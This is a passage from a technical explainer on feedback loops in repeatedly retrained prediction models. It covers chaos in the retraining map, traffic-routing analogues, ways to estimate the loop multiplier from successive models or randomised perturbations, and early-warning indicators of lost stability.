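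The formula measures gaps in log-odds, but an operator would probably measure them in x. The map's slope in x equals its slope in log-odds multiplied by x′(1 − x′) divided by x(1 − x), where x′ is the next value. When the slopes are multiplied along a trajectory, the top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the next, leaving only the first and last terms. Averaging over many retrains makes their effect vanish, so both scales give the same exponent. Chotibut and colleagues used the slope in x, averaged over 2,000 rounds, to map which settings give stable cycles and which give chaos.

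An operator rarely knows the retraining map. Estimating the exponent from a short, noisy record is a much harder problem.

### Why a three-step cycle implies chaos

Piliouras and Yu's theorem concerns Li-Yorke chaos, which Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke defined in 1975. A map has it if there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the trajectories from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart. Li and Yorke proved that if a continuous map of an interval into itself has a three-step cycle, it is chaotic in this sense and also has cycles of every other length.

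To find a three-step cycle, Piliouras and Yu look for a trajectory that rises on the first step but is below its starting point after the third. By an earlier theorem, a three-step cycle exists whenever such a trajectory does. They number the features so that v is below one half, and construct the trajectory for large u as follows.

1. Some x₀ below the stable point has the successor x₁ = 1 − 1/u, which is close to the top of the range.
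2. From there the weight is far too high, and the correction lowers the log-odds by nearly u(1 − v). The next value, x₂, is almost 0.
3. The correction upwards can raise the log-odds by at most uv. Since v is below one half, this is less than the fall, and x₃ ends up below x₀.

The argument works only if the stable point v is not exactly one half. If it were, the weight would recover about as much as it fell and could return to its earlier value. Piliouras and Yu state this condition in the lemma they use to prove their main theorem, but not in the theorem itself.

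The theorem shows that for any learning rate, however small, there is a "carrying capacity" for L beyond which the loop is chaotic, but it does not calculate that capacity. Lowering the learning rate only raises the limit. With η = 0.005 instead of 0.05, the loop has a stable point until L is about 94. In the simulated market, a three-step cycle first appears at an L of about 17, so the argument from a three-step cycle does not apply at L = 14. But a six-step cycle exists there, and Chotibut and colleagues cite a result that an interval map with any cycle whose length is not a power of two has positive topological entropy, meaning that the number of distinguishable trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Positive topological entropy implies Li-Yorke chaos.

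### What an operator would actually see

A retraining loop can be chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense and still settle into a regular cycle, because the uncountable set may be so small that a randomly chosen start has zero probability of landing in it. This happens in the simulated market at L = 17.4, where u is 18.4. The map has a three-step cycle, so it is chaotic by Li and Yorke's definition. But that cycle is also strongly attracting, with a negative Lyapunov exponent, and from almost every start the loop ends up repeating 0.941, 0.159 and 0.9997 in that order. Chotibut and colleagues found many such windows, with stable cycles appearing and disappearing as u grows.

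Piliouras and Yu write that small perturbations grow exponentially fast beyond the carrying capacity. The theorem does not prove this for a typical starting point, and the claim is false inside a periodic window. The calculation at L = 14 is better evidence of chaos that an operator would notice, although a hundred retrains cannot rule out a very long cycle.

To test whether the pattern depends on exact gradients, Piliouras and Yu also ran simulations with gradients estimated from samples of 10 and 100 data points. The motion at L = 14 stayed irregular, and the loops with small learning rates still approached 0.7. The convergent runs are more informative, because noise makes any sequence irregular. For example, the two lowest values in the eight-step cycle at L = 13 are 0.346 and 0.365, and a little sampling error would make them hard to tell apart. A plot of that loop with noise would look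 much like the chaotic one.

### Feedback or step size

The chaos depends on u, which combines how strongly the predictors move the outcome with how large a step they take. If L is 0, predictions have no influence, but a learning rate of 0.75 also gives u = 15 and exactly the same chaotic sequence, because the training procedure overshoots a fixed target. Irregularity in the models alone therefore doesn't show that a system is disturbing its own data.

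Complete refitting changes the picture in the opposite direction. Suppose that in each round the funds find the best x for the latest data instead of taking one step towards it. The next weight is then

0.7 − L·(x − 0.7)

held between 0 and 1. This is a straight line with b = −L, so the stable point is lost at L = 1 rather than 8.5. Beyond that it can only alternate, as clipped downward lines do, and at L = 14 it switches between 0 and 1. In this market small steps keep the loop stable under much stronger feedback, and they also make chaos possible once that protection runs out. A team that continues training from the last model's weights is closer to Piliouras and Yu's rule, while a team that trains each model from scratch is closer to the straight line.

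The assumption that all predictors are identical matters less than it might seem. If two funds in the same market start with different weights but share the learning rate of 0.05, each round reduces the difference between their log-odds by exactly the difference between their weights, without ever overshooting zero. The funds therefore converge even while the market as a whole is chaotic, but two copies of the entire market diverge, as the twin run did. A twin run needs separate data for each copy, because two models that learn from the same data can converge even in a chaotic loop.

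Piliouras and Yu liken each fund's influence to its capital and conclude that chaos becomes inevitable as more predictors join. This holds if each newcomer adds influence, but L doesn't change if newcomers only divide the same capital among more funds. An L of 14 is also extreme, since it means the outcome moves fourteen times as far as the forecasts, in the opposite direction.

### The same map in traffic

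Most of what mathematicians know about this map comes from routing games, in which drivers repeatedly choose between roads. In Chotibut and colleagues' version, x is the share of drivers on the first of two roads, and the travel time on each road is proportional to its traffic. Drivers shift towards the road that was faster last time. When traffic is light, they settle on the split that makes both travel times equal, but when it is heavy enough, so many leave the crowded road at once that the other becomes crowded instead. The split becomes unstable when u, which is proportional to the total traffic, passes the same value, 2/(v(1 − v)).

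When the two roads are identical, v is one half and chaos never appears. The split is stable up to u = 8, and beyond that nearly every start leads to a two-step cycle. As traffic grows, the cycle widens until almost everyone takes the same road and then switches next time, which doubles the average travel time. When the roads differ at all, enough traffic always produces Li-Yorke chaos, and Chotibut and colleagues extend this result to any number of roads. They also found settings, such as v = 0.61, where two cycles are stable at once and the one drivers end up in depends on the starting split.

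Reducing the learning rate over time does not always stop the chaos. Chotibut and colleagues show that if the rate falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, traffic that grows as √t is enough to keep the system chaotic. The equivalent in retraining would be a platform that makes smaller and smaller updates while its influence on users keeps growing.

Whether a loop settles, cycles or becomes chaotic can depend on the exact update rule. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, compared two textbook versions of multiplicative weights. One multiplies the weight of a choice by (1 − ε) raised to the power of its cost, where ε is the learning rate, and the other multiplies it by 1 − ε × cost. For small ε they are nearly the same. With two drivers, two roads and an ε very close to 1, the first version gave a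 two-step cycle when the roads were identical and chaos when one road's cost was 1.4 times the other's. The second version converged in both cases, and they also proved that its average cost to the group, suitably measured, falls at every step in all games of this kind. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, studied three learning rules that become identical when the steps are infinitely small. With steps of ordinary size, the rules can behave drastically differently even in very simple symmetric games.

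Recent work has tested whether chaos still occurs when the learners are more realistic. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, prove that it can arise in a large population even when the learners are of different types. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023), in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, found that the system can stay out of chaos when drivers discount older experience. Steier (2026), in *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games*, derived period doubling and an explicit three-step cycle from a general theory of learning in games, again with large steps and two choices.

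*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) adds a second number to the map, the drivers' slowly changing belief about the risk of a rare disaster on one road. With x alone, every start strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the stable point whenever b is between −1 and 1. With the belief included, the stable point can attract nearby starts while other starts lead to a lasting cycle or to chaos. Very high learning rates then produce regular cycles instead of chaos. Real retraining loops usually carry some memory of this kind, in old training data or in users' habits, so a large disturbance may push them into a permanent cycle even when the multiplier is well inside the stable range.

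## Measuring the strength of feedback from successive retrains

A team can make a first estimate of the loop multiplier b from three consecutive models, long before anyone can see whether the loop will settle. The calculation compares each model's predictions with its successor's, so the team has to start keeping the necessary records at the first launch.

### What to store at every retrain

The basic record is each model's predictions on one fixed reference set, such as a few thousand cases whose features never change. If the cases changed, a shift in predictions might come from them rather than the model. The set should include enough cases of each kind the team may later want to examine separately.

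| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Predictions on the reference set | Differences between them show how far each retrain moved the model |
| Start and end of the training window | With the deployment dates, these show which earlier models influenced the data |
| Deployment date | A window may contain data from more than one model |
| Random seed and training settings | The team can repeat a training run and change only the seed |
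| The prediction served for each training example | The team can compare outcomes with what people were actually shown |

When the training window spans several retrains, comparing neighbouring models does not give a one-step multiplier. For example, if a platform retrains monthly on the last three months of data, each model responds to three predecessors.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the team should store log-odds as well as probabilities. Hardt shows that if people's responses shift the log-odds in proportion to the model's score, retraining with logistic loss follows the straight-line rule exactly in log-odds, while the probabilities follow a curve.

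### The successive-change estimator

Let p(t) be the list of model t's predictions on the reference set. In the linear loop,

p(t+1) = s + b·p(t)

where s now holds one value for each case. Write Δ(t) = p(t+1) − p(t) for the change at one retrain. Subtracting the rule for one retrain from the rule for the next removes s and leaves

Δ(t+1) = b·Δ(t)

Each change is therefore b times the one before. To get a single number from many predictions, Hardt takes the inner product of the two changes, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and divides it by the squared length of the first:

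b = Δ(t+1)·Δ(t) / ‖Δ(t)‖²

Suppose the reference set has three videos, and three successive models predict these watch times in minutes:

| | Video A | Video B | Video C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model 1 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Model 2 | 6.8 | 5.36 | 3.92 |

The first change is (1, 0.2, −0.6) and the second is (0.8, 0.16, −0.48). Their inner product is 0.8 + 0.032 + 0.288 = 1.12, and the squared length of the first is 1 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 1.4. The multiplier is 1.12/1.4 = 0.8.

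The stable point is (p(1) − b·p(0))/(1 − b). The numerator is (2, 1.2, 0.4), and dividing by 0.2 gives (10, 6, 2). Hardt points out that a team can stop after two retrains and deploy the stable point instead of waiting for the loop to settle. The method also works on a loop that diverges. The first three values of the earlier loop with b = 1.2 were 0, 1 and 2.2, and they give the correct multiplier of 1.2 and stable point of −5.

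The stable point is much more sensitive to error than the multiplier, because the formula divides by 1 − b. If the team had estimated the multiplier at 0.85 instead of 0.8, it would have put video A's stable prediction at 11.7 minutes instead of 10.

A penalty on large predictions also changes what the ratio means. If training adds δ times the squared prediction to the squared error, Hardt's formula gives the response strength divided by 1 + δ. This is the right multiplier for the loop with the penalty in place. But with δ = 0.25, a measured ratio of 0.8 means that each predicted minute adds a full minute of viewing, so the loop would have no stable point without the penalty.

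### Different multipliers in different segments

When feedback differs between kinds of cases, Hardt's formula still works for each case separately, by dividing the case's second change by its first. But the first change in a single case is often close to zero, which makes the division unreliable, so it is safer to apply the full formula within each segment.

A single figure for the whole reference set can hide an unstable segment, because it averages the segments' multipliers, weighted by their squared changes. Suppose 90% of the videos have a multiplier of 0.4, the newest 10% have a multiplier of 1.2, and all of them change by the same amount at the first retrain. The overall estimate is then 0.48, which looks safe even though the new videos' predictions change more with each retrain. The estimate rises to 0.80 and then 1.12 at the next two retrains, because the unstable segment makes up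 more and more of the total change. An operator might conclude that feedback was getting stronger when neither segment's multiplier had changed.

If segments or parameters influence each other, a matrix B replaces b, and Δ(t+1) = B·Δ(t). Hardt shows that for d parameters, d linearly independent changes and the changes that follow them determine B. The earlier platform, with one weight for its home page and one for search, therefore needs four models, which give three changes. Its models deviated from the stable point by (0, 1), (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25) and (1.5, 0.125), so the changes were (2, −0.5), (0, −0.25) and (−0.5, −0.125). B turns the first change into the second and the second into the third, which gives four equations. Solving them gives rows of (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), the matrix that generated the example. The team can then check the eigenvalues as it would before launch.

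The single-number formula would have given 0.03 and then 0.5 for the same platform. It can also miss an instability. If each change is a quarter turn from the last and 10% longer, the inner product of successive changes is always zero, so the estimate is zero even though the loop is spiralling outwards. Comparing the lengths of successive changes as well would reveal the growth.

Estimating a feedback matrix for a model with 1,000 weights would require 1,002 consecutive versions, or more than 80 years of monthly retraining. In practice, a team can estimate such a matrix only for a few segment averages.

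### Why noise looks like damped oscillation

No two training runs produce identical models, because the data sample and the random seed differ. This noise is small compared with the real changes when a loop is far from its stable point, but near that point it can make up almost all of the change, and the estimator then fails badly.

Let e(t) be the deviation of one prediction from its stable value, and suppose each retrain adds independent noise ε:

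e(t+1) = b·e(t) + ε(t+1)

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregression. If b is below 1 in size, the deviations eventually have a constant variance V. Deviations one retrain apart have covariance bV, and those two retrains apart have covariance b²V. The two parts of Hardt's ratio then have these expected values:

- The squared change, (e(t+1) − e(t))², averages V − 2bV + V = 2(1 − b)V.
- The product of successive changes, (e(t+2) − e(t+1))·(e(t+1) − e(t)), averages bV − b²V − V + bV = −(1 − b)²V.

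Dividing the second by the first gives −(1 − b)/2. A loop with no feedback therefore gives about −0.5, the same as a loop in which each retrain overshoots and corrects by half. This happens because both changes involve the middle model. If that model happens to be too high, the change into it is up and the change out of it is down.

When real movement and noise are both present, the result lies in between. If noise accounts for half of the squared change, a true multiplier of 0.8 is estimated as 0.35, the average of 0.8 and −0.1. Collecting more retrains doesn't remove this bias. One sign of it is that the changes stay about the same size, whereas in a real damped oscillation with b = −0.5 they halve every time.

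### Allowing for the noise

A direct way to measure the noise is to train several copies of the model on the same data with different seeds. If successive deployed models differ no more than these copies do, the ratio of their changes is a poor measure of feedback. Changing only the seed doesn't capture sampling noise, so the team should also train copies on separate random samples from the window.

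A spare copy can also remove the bias. Let p′(t+1) be a model trained alongside p(t+1) but never deployed, and use it in place of the middle model in the earlier change:

b ≈ (p(t+2) − p(t+1))·(p′(t+1) − p(t)) / [(p(t+1) − p(t))·(p′(t+1) − p(t))]

The deployed copy and the spare have independent noise, so on average the noise adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator. This holds for sampling noise only if the two copies learn from separate data. Both the numerator and the denominator can be near zero close to the stable point, so the team should also sum each over several retrains before dividing.

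If no spare copies exist, the team can regress each model's predictions on the previous model's, using the whole history. Each reference case needs its own intercept. Otherwise, the slope will be near 1 whatever the feedback, mostly because popular videos stay popular. Estimating the intercepts biases the estimate of the slope, b, downward, but *Back to Feedback* (2025), which covers data on many units over time, shows that the bias is only about (1 + b)/T over T periods. Adding (1 + the estimated slope)/T to the estimate removes most of it.

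The table shows roughly what each method gives on average for a loop that fluctuates around its stable point for twelve retrains.

| True b | Ratio of successive changes | Regression | Corrected regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.54 | −0.50 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The usual margins of error for such a regression assume that the cases are independent. Predictions from one model all depend on the same weights, so a thousand reference cases may provide only as much information as a few dozen independent ones.

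In a settled loop, the ratio r equals −(1 − b)/2, so b can also be calculated as 1 + 2r. Phillips and Han (2008), in *Gaussian Inference in AR(1) Time Series with or without a Unit Root*, base an estimator on first differences in this way and report virtually no bias in small samples. But the formula is valid only when noise drives the changes. In the three-video example, where the changes are real, it would turn a correct 0.8 into 2.6.

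### When the environment changes

All of these estimates assume that s stays the same, apart from independent noise. If it drifts, the rule for successive changes gains another term:

Δ(t+1) = b·Δ(t) + s(t+1) − s(t)

Hardt warns that the ratio then no longer isolates the feedback, unless the team knows something about how the environment moves. If viewing rises by the same amount every month for outside reasons, every change eventually has the same size and the ratio is 1, even with no feedback. Seasons can cause the opposite error. In the earlier example with b = 0.5 and two retrains a year, the predictions alternated between 2.67 and 3.33, so successive changes were equal and opposite and the ratio was −1. Regressing each model on the previous one also gives −1.

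The strength of the feedback, b, may also change, for example when a platform redesigns its home page. The next change in the prediction then includes an extra term, the change in b multiplied by the whole prediction rather than by its latest change. If the prediction is 5 minutes and b rises from 0.80 to 0.82, this term is 0.1 minutes, which could be larger than everything else near the stable point. Passive records cannot separate these effects without further assumptions, however many retrains they cover.

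### Perturbing the deployed model on purpose

A team can avoid the problem by changing some predictions at random and measuring what follows. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed this test for a search engine, where many systems used each other's outputs and nobody could list every route by which a prediction might return as data. It has three steps:

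1. Compute the prediction for each case and draw a small random number, ν, independently of everything else.
2. Deploy the prediction plus ν, and record both.
3. Regress the next prediction for the same case on ν. The slope is the strength of the feedback.

Seasons, trends and the quality of the item have no connection with ν, so a systematic relation between ν and the next prediction can only come from deployment. The standard error of the slope is about

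(spread of the next predictions) / (spread of ν × √n)

where n is the number of cases and the spreads are standard deviations. With 100,000 cases, predictions that vary by 2 minutes and noise of 0.1 minutes, it is 0.06. Wager and colleagues improve on this by first subtracting what today's prediction already reveals about the next one. If that leaves a spread of 0.5 minutes, the standard error falls to 0.016, which is precise enough to tell a multiplier of 0.9 from one of 1.

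Their predictor kept the same weights throughout, and feedback reached it through its input features. The method needs adjusting for a retraining loop, because a new model fits all the cases together and independent noise on single cases mostly averages out of its weights. The team can instead regress the outcome, such as watch time, on the noise ν. If the response is linear and training fits it fully by squared error, the slope is b. Or the team can shift the predictions for a whole segment by one random amount, which the next model can learn.

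Perturbing only a random slice of traffic limits the harm to users. The team should then measure the response inside the slice, since a 5% slice has only about a twentieth of the full effect on the next model. But if a navigation service changes its forecasts for one driver in a hundred, congestion hardly moves, so the test would miss the feedback that appears when every driver gets the new forecast. Such a service would have to randomise whole cities or days. In a recommender, a slice can instead overestimate the feedback, because a promoted video takes viewing from others, and promoting all of them would add much less viewing per video.

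*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains why ordinary logs are usually not enough to measure feedback, even if they include the predictions. A deterministic model always gives the same prediction for the same features. If good videos always get high predictions, the data cannot show how much of the viewing came from quality and how much from prominence. Adding random noise to the predictions breaks this link between features and predictions. Two other situations can break it without an experiment. The platform may round its predictions, so that nearly identical cases get different values, or the deployed model may be a more complicated function of the features than the features' direct effect on the outcome. Both situations require assumptions about the outcome that a team would have to defend, whereas the team controls the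 random noise itself.

The published trials of the perturbation test use simulated feedback. In a pilot with a real search-engine classifier, Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to about 50,000 historical records, using half a dozen rules that violated the test's assumption that feedback is additive. The test still recovered the general shape of the response, although they had to specify in advance where the response might jump.

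Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015), in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, simulated a year of weekly predictions for 100,000 items, with a feedback strength of 0.3 and natural outcome noise of 1. They used the test to estimate the feedback and subtract it. Injected noise of 0.1 gave erratic corrections, and noise of 1.3 spoiled the early predictions without making later ones much steadier. About 0.7 worked best, but that is a lot of noise to add to a live product. A team that only wants to measure the feedback, not correct every prediction, can use much less noise.

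### A randomised measurement from web search

Randomised evidence exists for one part of the loop, the effect of ranking on clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, recruited more than 80 people to install a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random. Over five months and about 57,000 queries, moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. On queries that naturally had advertising or shopping boxes above the results, the loss reached 66% when the extension left those boxes in place. The effect appeared larger still on Bing, but that estimate came from fewer queries and had wider margins of error.

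To calculate a loop multiplier from these figures, a team would also need to know how far a change in the prediction moves an item in the ranking, and how strongly the next model responds to the lost clicks. But the figures show that the response can be very steep when two items have similar predictions. Suppose a result at the top gets clicks on 30% of searches, and lowering its predicted click rate by one percentage point moves it to second place. A 42% loss of clicks would lower its actual click rate by 12.6 percentage points, more than twelve times the change in the prediction. If its prediction were well ahead of the next result's, the same change would have no effect. A team testing a ranking system should therefore choose a perturbation close in size to the changes that retraining makes.

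### Hidden feedback loops and the distribution of errors

Some teams have no reference predictions from earlier models, only a history of prediction errors. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) study how feedback affects such errors. They treat each round of training, predicting and collecting data as a rule that turns one probability distribution into the next. The rule may be random and may change over time.

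The main theorem of Veprikov and colleagues assumes that the distribution of errors stays under a fixed curve that is squeezed or stretched by a factor ψ at each round. If ψ grows without limit, the errors concentrate at zero, which they call a positive feedback loop. If ψ shrinks to zero, the errors spread out without limit, which they call error amplification. If ψ approaches a nonzero constant, and the distribution changes only by this rescaling, the distribution stops changing. The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes a given training method will produce, and it doesn't cover a ψ that keeps rising and falling, as might happen in a cycle.

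Errors can shrink to zero without the model having improved. If each prediction causes an outcome equal to it, then b is 1, no outside signal remains, and retraining reproduces any model with no error, however wrong it was at the start.

The experiments use two synthetic data sets of 2,000 items and linear regression models. Usage is the probability that a new item's true outcome is replaced by the model's prediction plus noise. Adherence multiplies the variance of that noise, so despite its name, a higher value means that people follow predictions less closely. With usage 1 and adherence 0, the errors collapsed towards zero. With usage 1 and adherence 3, they kept spreading, and with usage 0.1 and adherence 0.9, they hardly changed. Much of this follows from the design, which makes the noise proportional to the model's recent error. When usage is 1, an adherence of 3 feeds back larger errors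 every time. The experiments therefore confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about how real users respond.

Veprikov and colleagues suggest tracking the density of errors at zero, the share of errors in a narrow band around zero, and the variance of the errors. A rising density with a falling variance suggests that outcomes are increasingly copying the predictions, and the reverse suggests that errors are growing. They also plot the logarithm of the density at zero against time. The plot is a straight line if the errors only rescale and the rule stays fixed. In a simulation whose rule changed over time, a straight line fitted poorly. But one simulation with a fixed rule gave two straight segments, so a bend doesn't prove that the rule has changed.

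The density at zero also rises when a model is actually getting better. To distinguish the two cases, a team needs outcomes that its predictions did not influence, such as those from visitors who never saw a recommendation. If errors fall on ordinary traffic but not on those outcomes, the apparent improvement probably comes from the feedback loop.

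## Warning signs before stability is lost

The loop multiplier b can change over time. If a platform displays its predictions more prominently, or collects less data from outside the model's influence, b may rise from 0.6 towards 1 over several years. Researchers in ecology, climate science and medicine have tried to predict such losses of stability from a system's ordinary fluctuations, without knowing the rule that governs the system. Most of their indicators rely on critical slowing down, which means that a system recovers from disturbances more slowly as it nears a loss of stability.

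### Critical slowing down in a noisy loop

In the noisy loop of the previous section, each deviation from the stable point is b times the last one plus fresh noise. If the noise has variance σ² and b stays below 1 in size, the variance V of the deviations satisfies V = b²V + σ², so

V = σ²/(1 − b²)

The lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between each deviation and the next. It equals their covariance, bV, divided by V, which is b. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) use the same two formulas in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* to explain why fluctuations should grow larger and more persistent before many kinds of abrupt change.

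The noise variance σ² is 1 throughout the table. The last column gives the average squared difference between one model and the next, 2σ²/(1 + b).

| b | Variance | Lag-one autocorrelation | Retrains to halve a deviation | Squared change per retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.99 | 69 | 1.01 |
| −0.5 | 1.33 | −0.5 | 1 | 4 |
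| −0.9 | 5.26 | −0.9 | 6.6 | 20 |
| −0.99 | 50.3 | −0.99 | 69 | 200 |

### Drifting near +1, alternating near −1

When b is close to +1, the model drifts and recovers slowly from disturbances. With b = 0.99 and a retrain every fortnight, a disturbance takes more than two and a half years to shrink by half. But each model differs from the last by little more than the noise, so a team that checks only how much each retrain changes the model will see nothing unusual.

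As b approaches −1, successive models land on opposite sides of the stable point, and the change at each retrain grows very large. The autocorrelation falls towards −1 instead of rising. In Piliouras and Yu's simulated market, b falls from −0.05 to −0.89 as the predictors' combined influence rises from 4 to 8, and with constant noise the variance would grow almost fivefold. An alert for rising autocorrelation would not go off during this increase, even though the two-step cycle begins at an influence of about 8.5.

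Averaging makes this worse. If a team retrains fortnightly but plots monthly averages, the alternation cancels out. As b goes from 0 to −0.9, the variance of single models rises from 1 to 5.26, but the variance of the average of two successive models falls from 0.5 to 0.26, so the loop would look increasingly stable on the monthly chart.

In loops with many parameters, the model can also rotate around its equilibrium as it is retrained. In *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023) explain that the lag-one autocorrelation rises before stability is lost if the system turns by less than a quarter circle per step, and falls if it turns by more. At exactly a quarter circle, the lag-one autocorrelation stays near zero, but the lag-two autocorrelation moves towards −1. A monitor should therefore cover several lags. In *Predicting the onset of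 period-doubling bifurcations via dominant eigenvalue extracted from autocorrelation*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fit the curve b^k to the autocorrelations at lags k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A team can then compare the estimated b with a fixed limit of −1 instead of looking only for a trend.

### A monitoring procedure

1. **Choose the series.** The average prediction for each segment of the fixed reference set is a good start, because an unstable segment can disappear in an overall average. *Time scale of resilience loss*, a study of water quality, warns that only a fraction of the variables in an ecosystem usually relate to a given transition, and that the others need not slow down at all. The training windows should not overlap. If a platform retrains monthly on three months of data, neighbouring models share two thirds of their data, which alone gives an autocorrelation of about 0.67.

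2. **Remove trend and season.** The usual method subtracts a smoothed version of the series. If the smoothing follows the data too closely, it also removes the slow wandering that signals an approach to +1. Fast alternation survives smoothing much better.

3. **Pick a window.** The team calculates the indicators over a stretch of the record, moves the stretch forward by one retrain and repeats. Bury and colleagues got better results with windows half as long as the record than with windows a quarter as long.

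4. **Calculate the variance and autocorrelation in each window.** Kendall's tau can summarise the trend. It counts the pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, subtracts the pairs in which it is lower, and divides by the number of pairs. A tau of 1 means a steady rise and −1 a steady fall.

5. **Measure recovery from a known shock.** The team adds a fixed amount to one segment's predictions for one deployment and follows the models afterwards. With b = 0.8, the deviation falls below half after four retrains, and with b = 0.9 after seven.

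6. **Compare the trend with simulated stable loops.** The team fits a loop with constant b to its record, simulates several hundred records of the same length and treats them in exactly the same way. It raises an alarm only if the real trend is stronger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

The simulations are necessary because the standard significance test for tau assumes independent values, but overlapping windows share most of their data. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, show a simulated stable system whose autocorrelation rose by chance with a tau of 0.7. Simulating loops in which b does rise is just as useful, because it shows how often the team's alarm would miss a real problem.

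In a short record, the shock provides the most information about b. The precision of the estimate depends on the sum of the squared deviations. Over n undisturbed retrains, this sum is about nσ²/(1 − b²), and a shock of size D adds about D²/(1 − b²) as it dies away. A shock ten times the size of the noise therefore adds as much as a hundred undisturbed retrains. Scheffer and colleagues point out that very small perturbations are enough in principle, so the test need not destabilize the system. In a noisy loop, however, smaller shocks give less precise estimates, so the team has to balance safety against precision.

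### What a year of fortnightly retrains can show

Suppose a platform retrains every fortnight, which gives 26 models in a year. Feedback strengthens halfway through, and b rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The team estimates b in each half by regressing each model's deviation on the previous one. The standard error is about

√((1 − b²)/n)

where n is the number of retrains. The regression also underestimates b by about (1 + 3b)/n, because the team has to estimate the stable point from the same short series. This bias is larger than the one for many independent cases in the previous section.

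| | First 13 retrains | Last 13 retrains |
|---|---|---|
| True b | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average estimate | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Standard error | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| True variance (noise = 1) | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Standard error of the variance | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Even without the bias, the rise of 0.3 in b is only about one standard error of the difference (0.29). If the team sets its alarm so that one stable loop in twenty triggers it, a true rise of this size would trigger it at best about one time in four. The variance doubles, but its standard error in the second half is larger than the increase. Each half would need about 49 retrains for the rise in b to equal two standard errors, and the two halves together would span nearly four years of records.

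Moving windows don't add information. A window of 13 has 14 possible positions, so a chart can show a smooth upward curve even though the data contain only two non-overlapping windows. The team also can't properly remove seasonal effects, because it has seen each part of the year only once.

Pooling the whole year gives a more precise estimate of b if b stays constant. If the corrected estimate is 0.8, its standard error is 0.12, and a range of two standard errors either side runs from 0.56 to 1.04, so the record can't distinguish a comfortably stable loop from one that has already lost stability. It is slightly easier to measure b as it approaches −1, because the bias is smaller there. True values of −0.5 and −0.8 would give average estimates of −0.46 and −0.69.

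### Detection and false alarms in other fields

Early evidence for these warning signs was encouraging. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes that found rising autocorrelation before every one. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

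Heart cells are the closest parallel to retraining, because heartbeats also come in discrete steps. Bury and colleagues analyzed recordings of small clusters of chick heart cells treated with a drug. In some clusters, the intervals between beats began to alternate between long and short, which is period doubling. They compared 23 recordings that led up to this change with 23 stretches from clusters whose rhythm did not change. Before period doubling, the variance mostly rose and the lag-one autocorrelation mostly fell, as the formulas predict.

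Bury and colleagues also trained a neural network on simulated series to identify which kind of instability was approaching. It correctly identified period doubling in 16 of the 23 recordings, and separated the two groups slightly better than the variance did. Ma and colleagues' estimate of b fell steadily towards −1 in 18 of the same 23 recordings.

These counts are hard to apply to a retraining loop. Of the 119 clusters in the original experiment, 58 developed irregular or more complex rhythms, and the test included none of them. The network was trained on series of 50 to 500 points, and a model retrained every fortnight takes almost two years to produce 50. All the simulated stable systems in its training had multipliers below 0.8 in size, so it never learned to recognise a loop that stays stable with a multiplier of 0.9.

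Boettiger and Hastings measured both kinds of error. They fitted a model with constant stability and a model with steadily declining stability to each of three records, then simulated 500 new records from each model. They compared two indicators, the trend in variance and how much better the declining model fitted than the constant one.

| Record | Points | Caught by variance, at 5% false alarms | Caught by model comparison, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance, at 90% caught | False alarms from model comparison, at 90% caught |
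|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a tank | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

On the two real records, rising variance was hardly better than chance as a warning sign, even though the test was favourable because the simulated transitions had exactly the form that the theory assumes. Comparing models did better in most cases. A team can do this by fitting its record once with a constant b and once with a b that changes steadily.

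The alarm threshold matters as much as the indicator. In the experiment reported in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, an alarm set at one standard deviation gave false positives in more than half of cases. Raising the threshold to two standard deviations cut the false positive rate to about 10%, and the alarm still detected up to 65% of the collapses.

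Early warning signals have performed worse on field data. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton series from nine lakes, 44 that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance, even though O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the trend and season adjustments that worked best on the transitioning series. The neural network results show why a detection rate is almost meaningless without its false-alarm rate. One network detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly classified only 20% of the other series. A version trained on rescaled data detected 12% of the transitions and correctly classified 77% of the other series.

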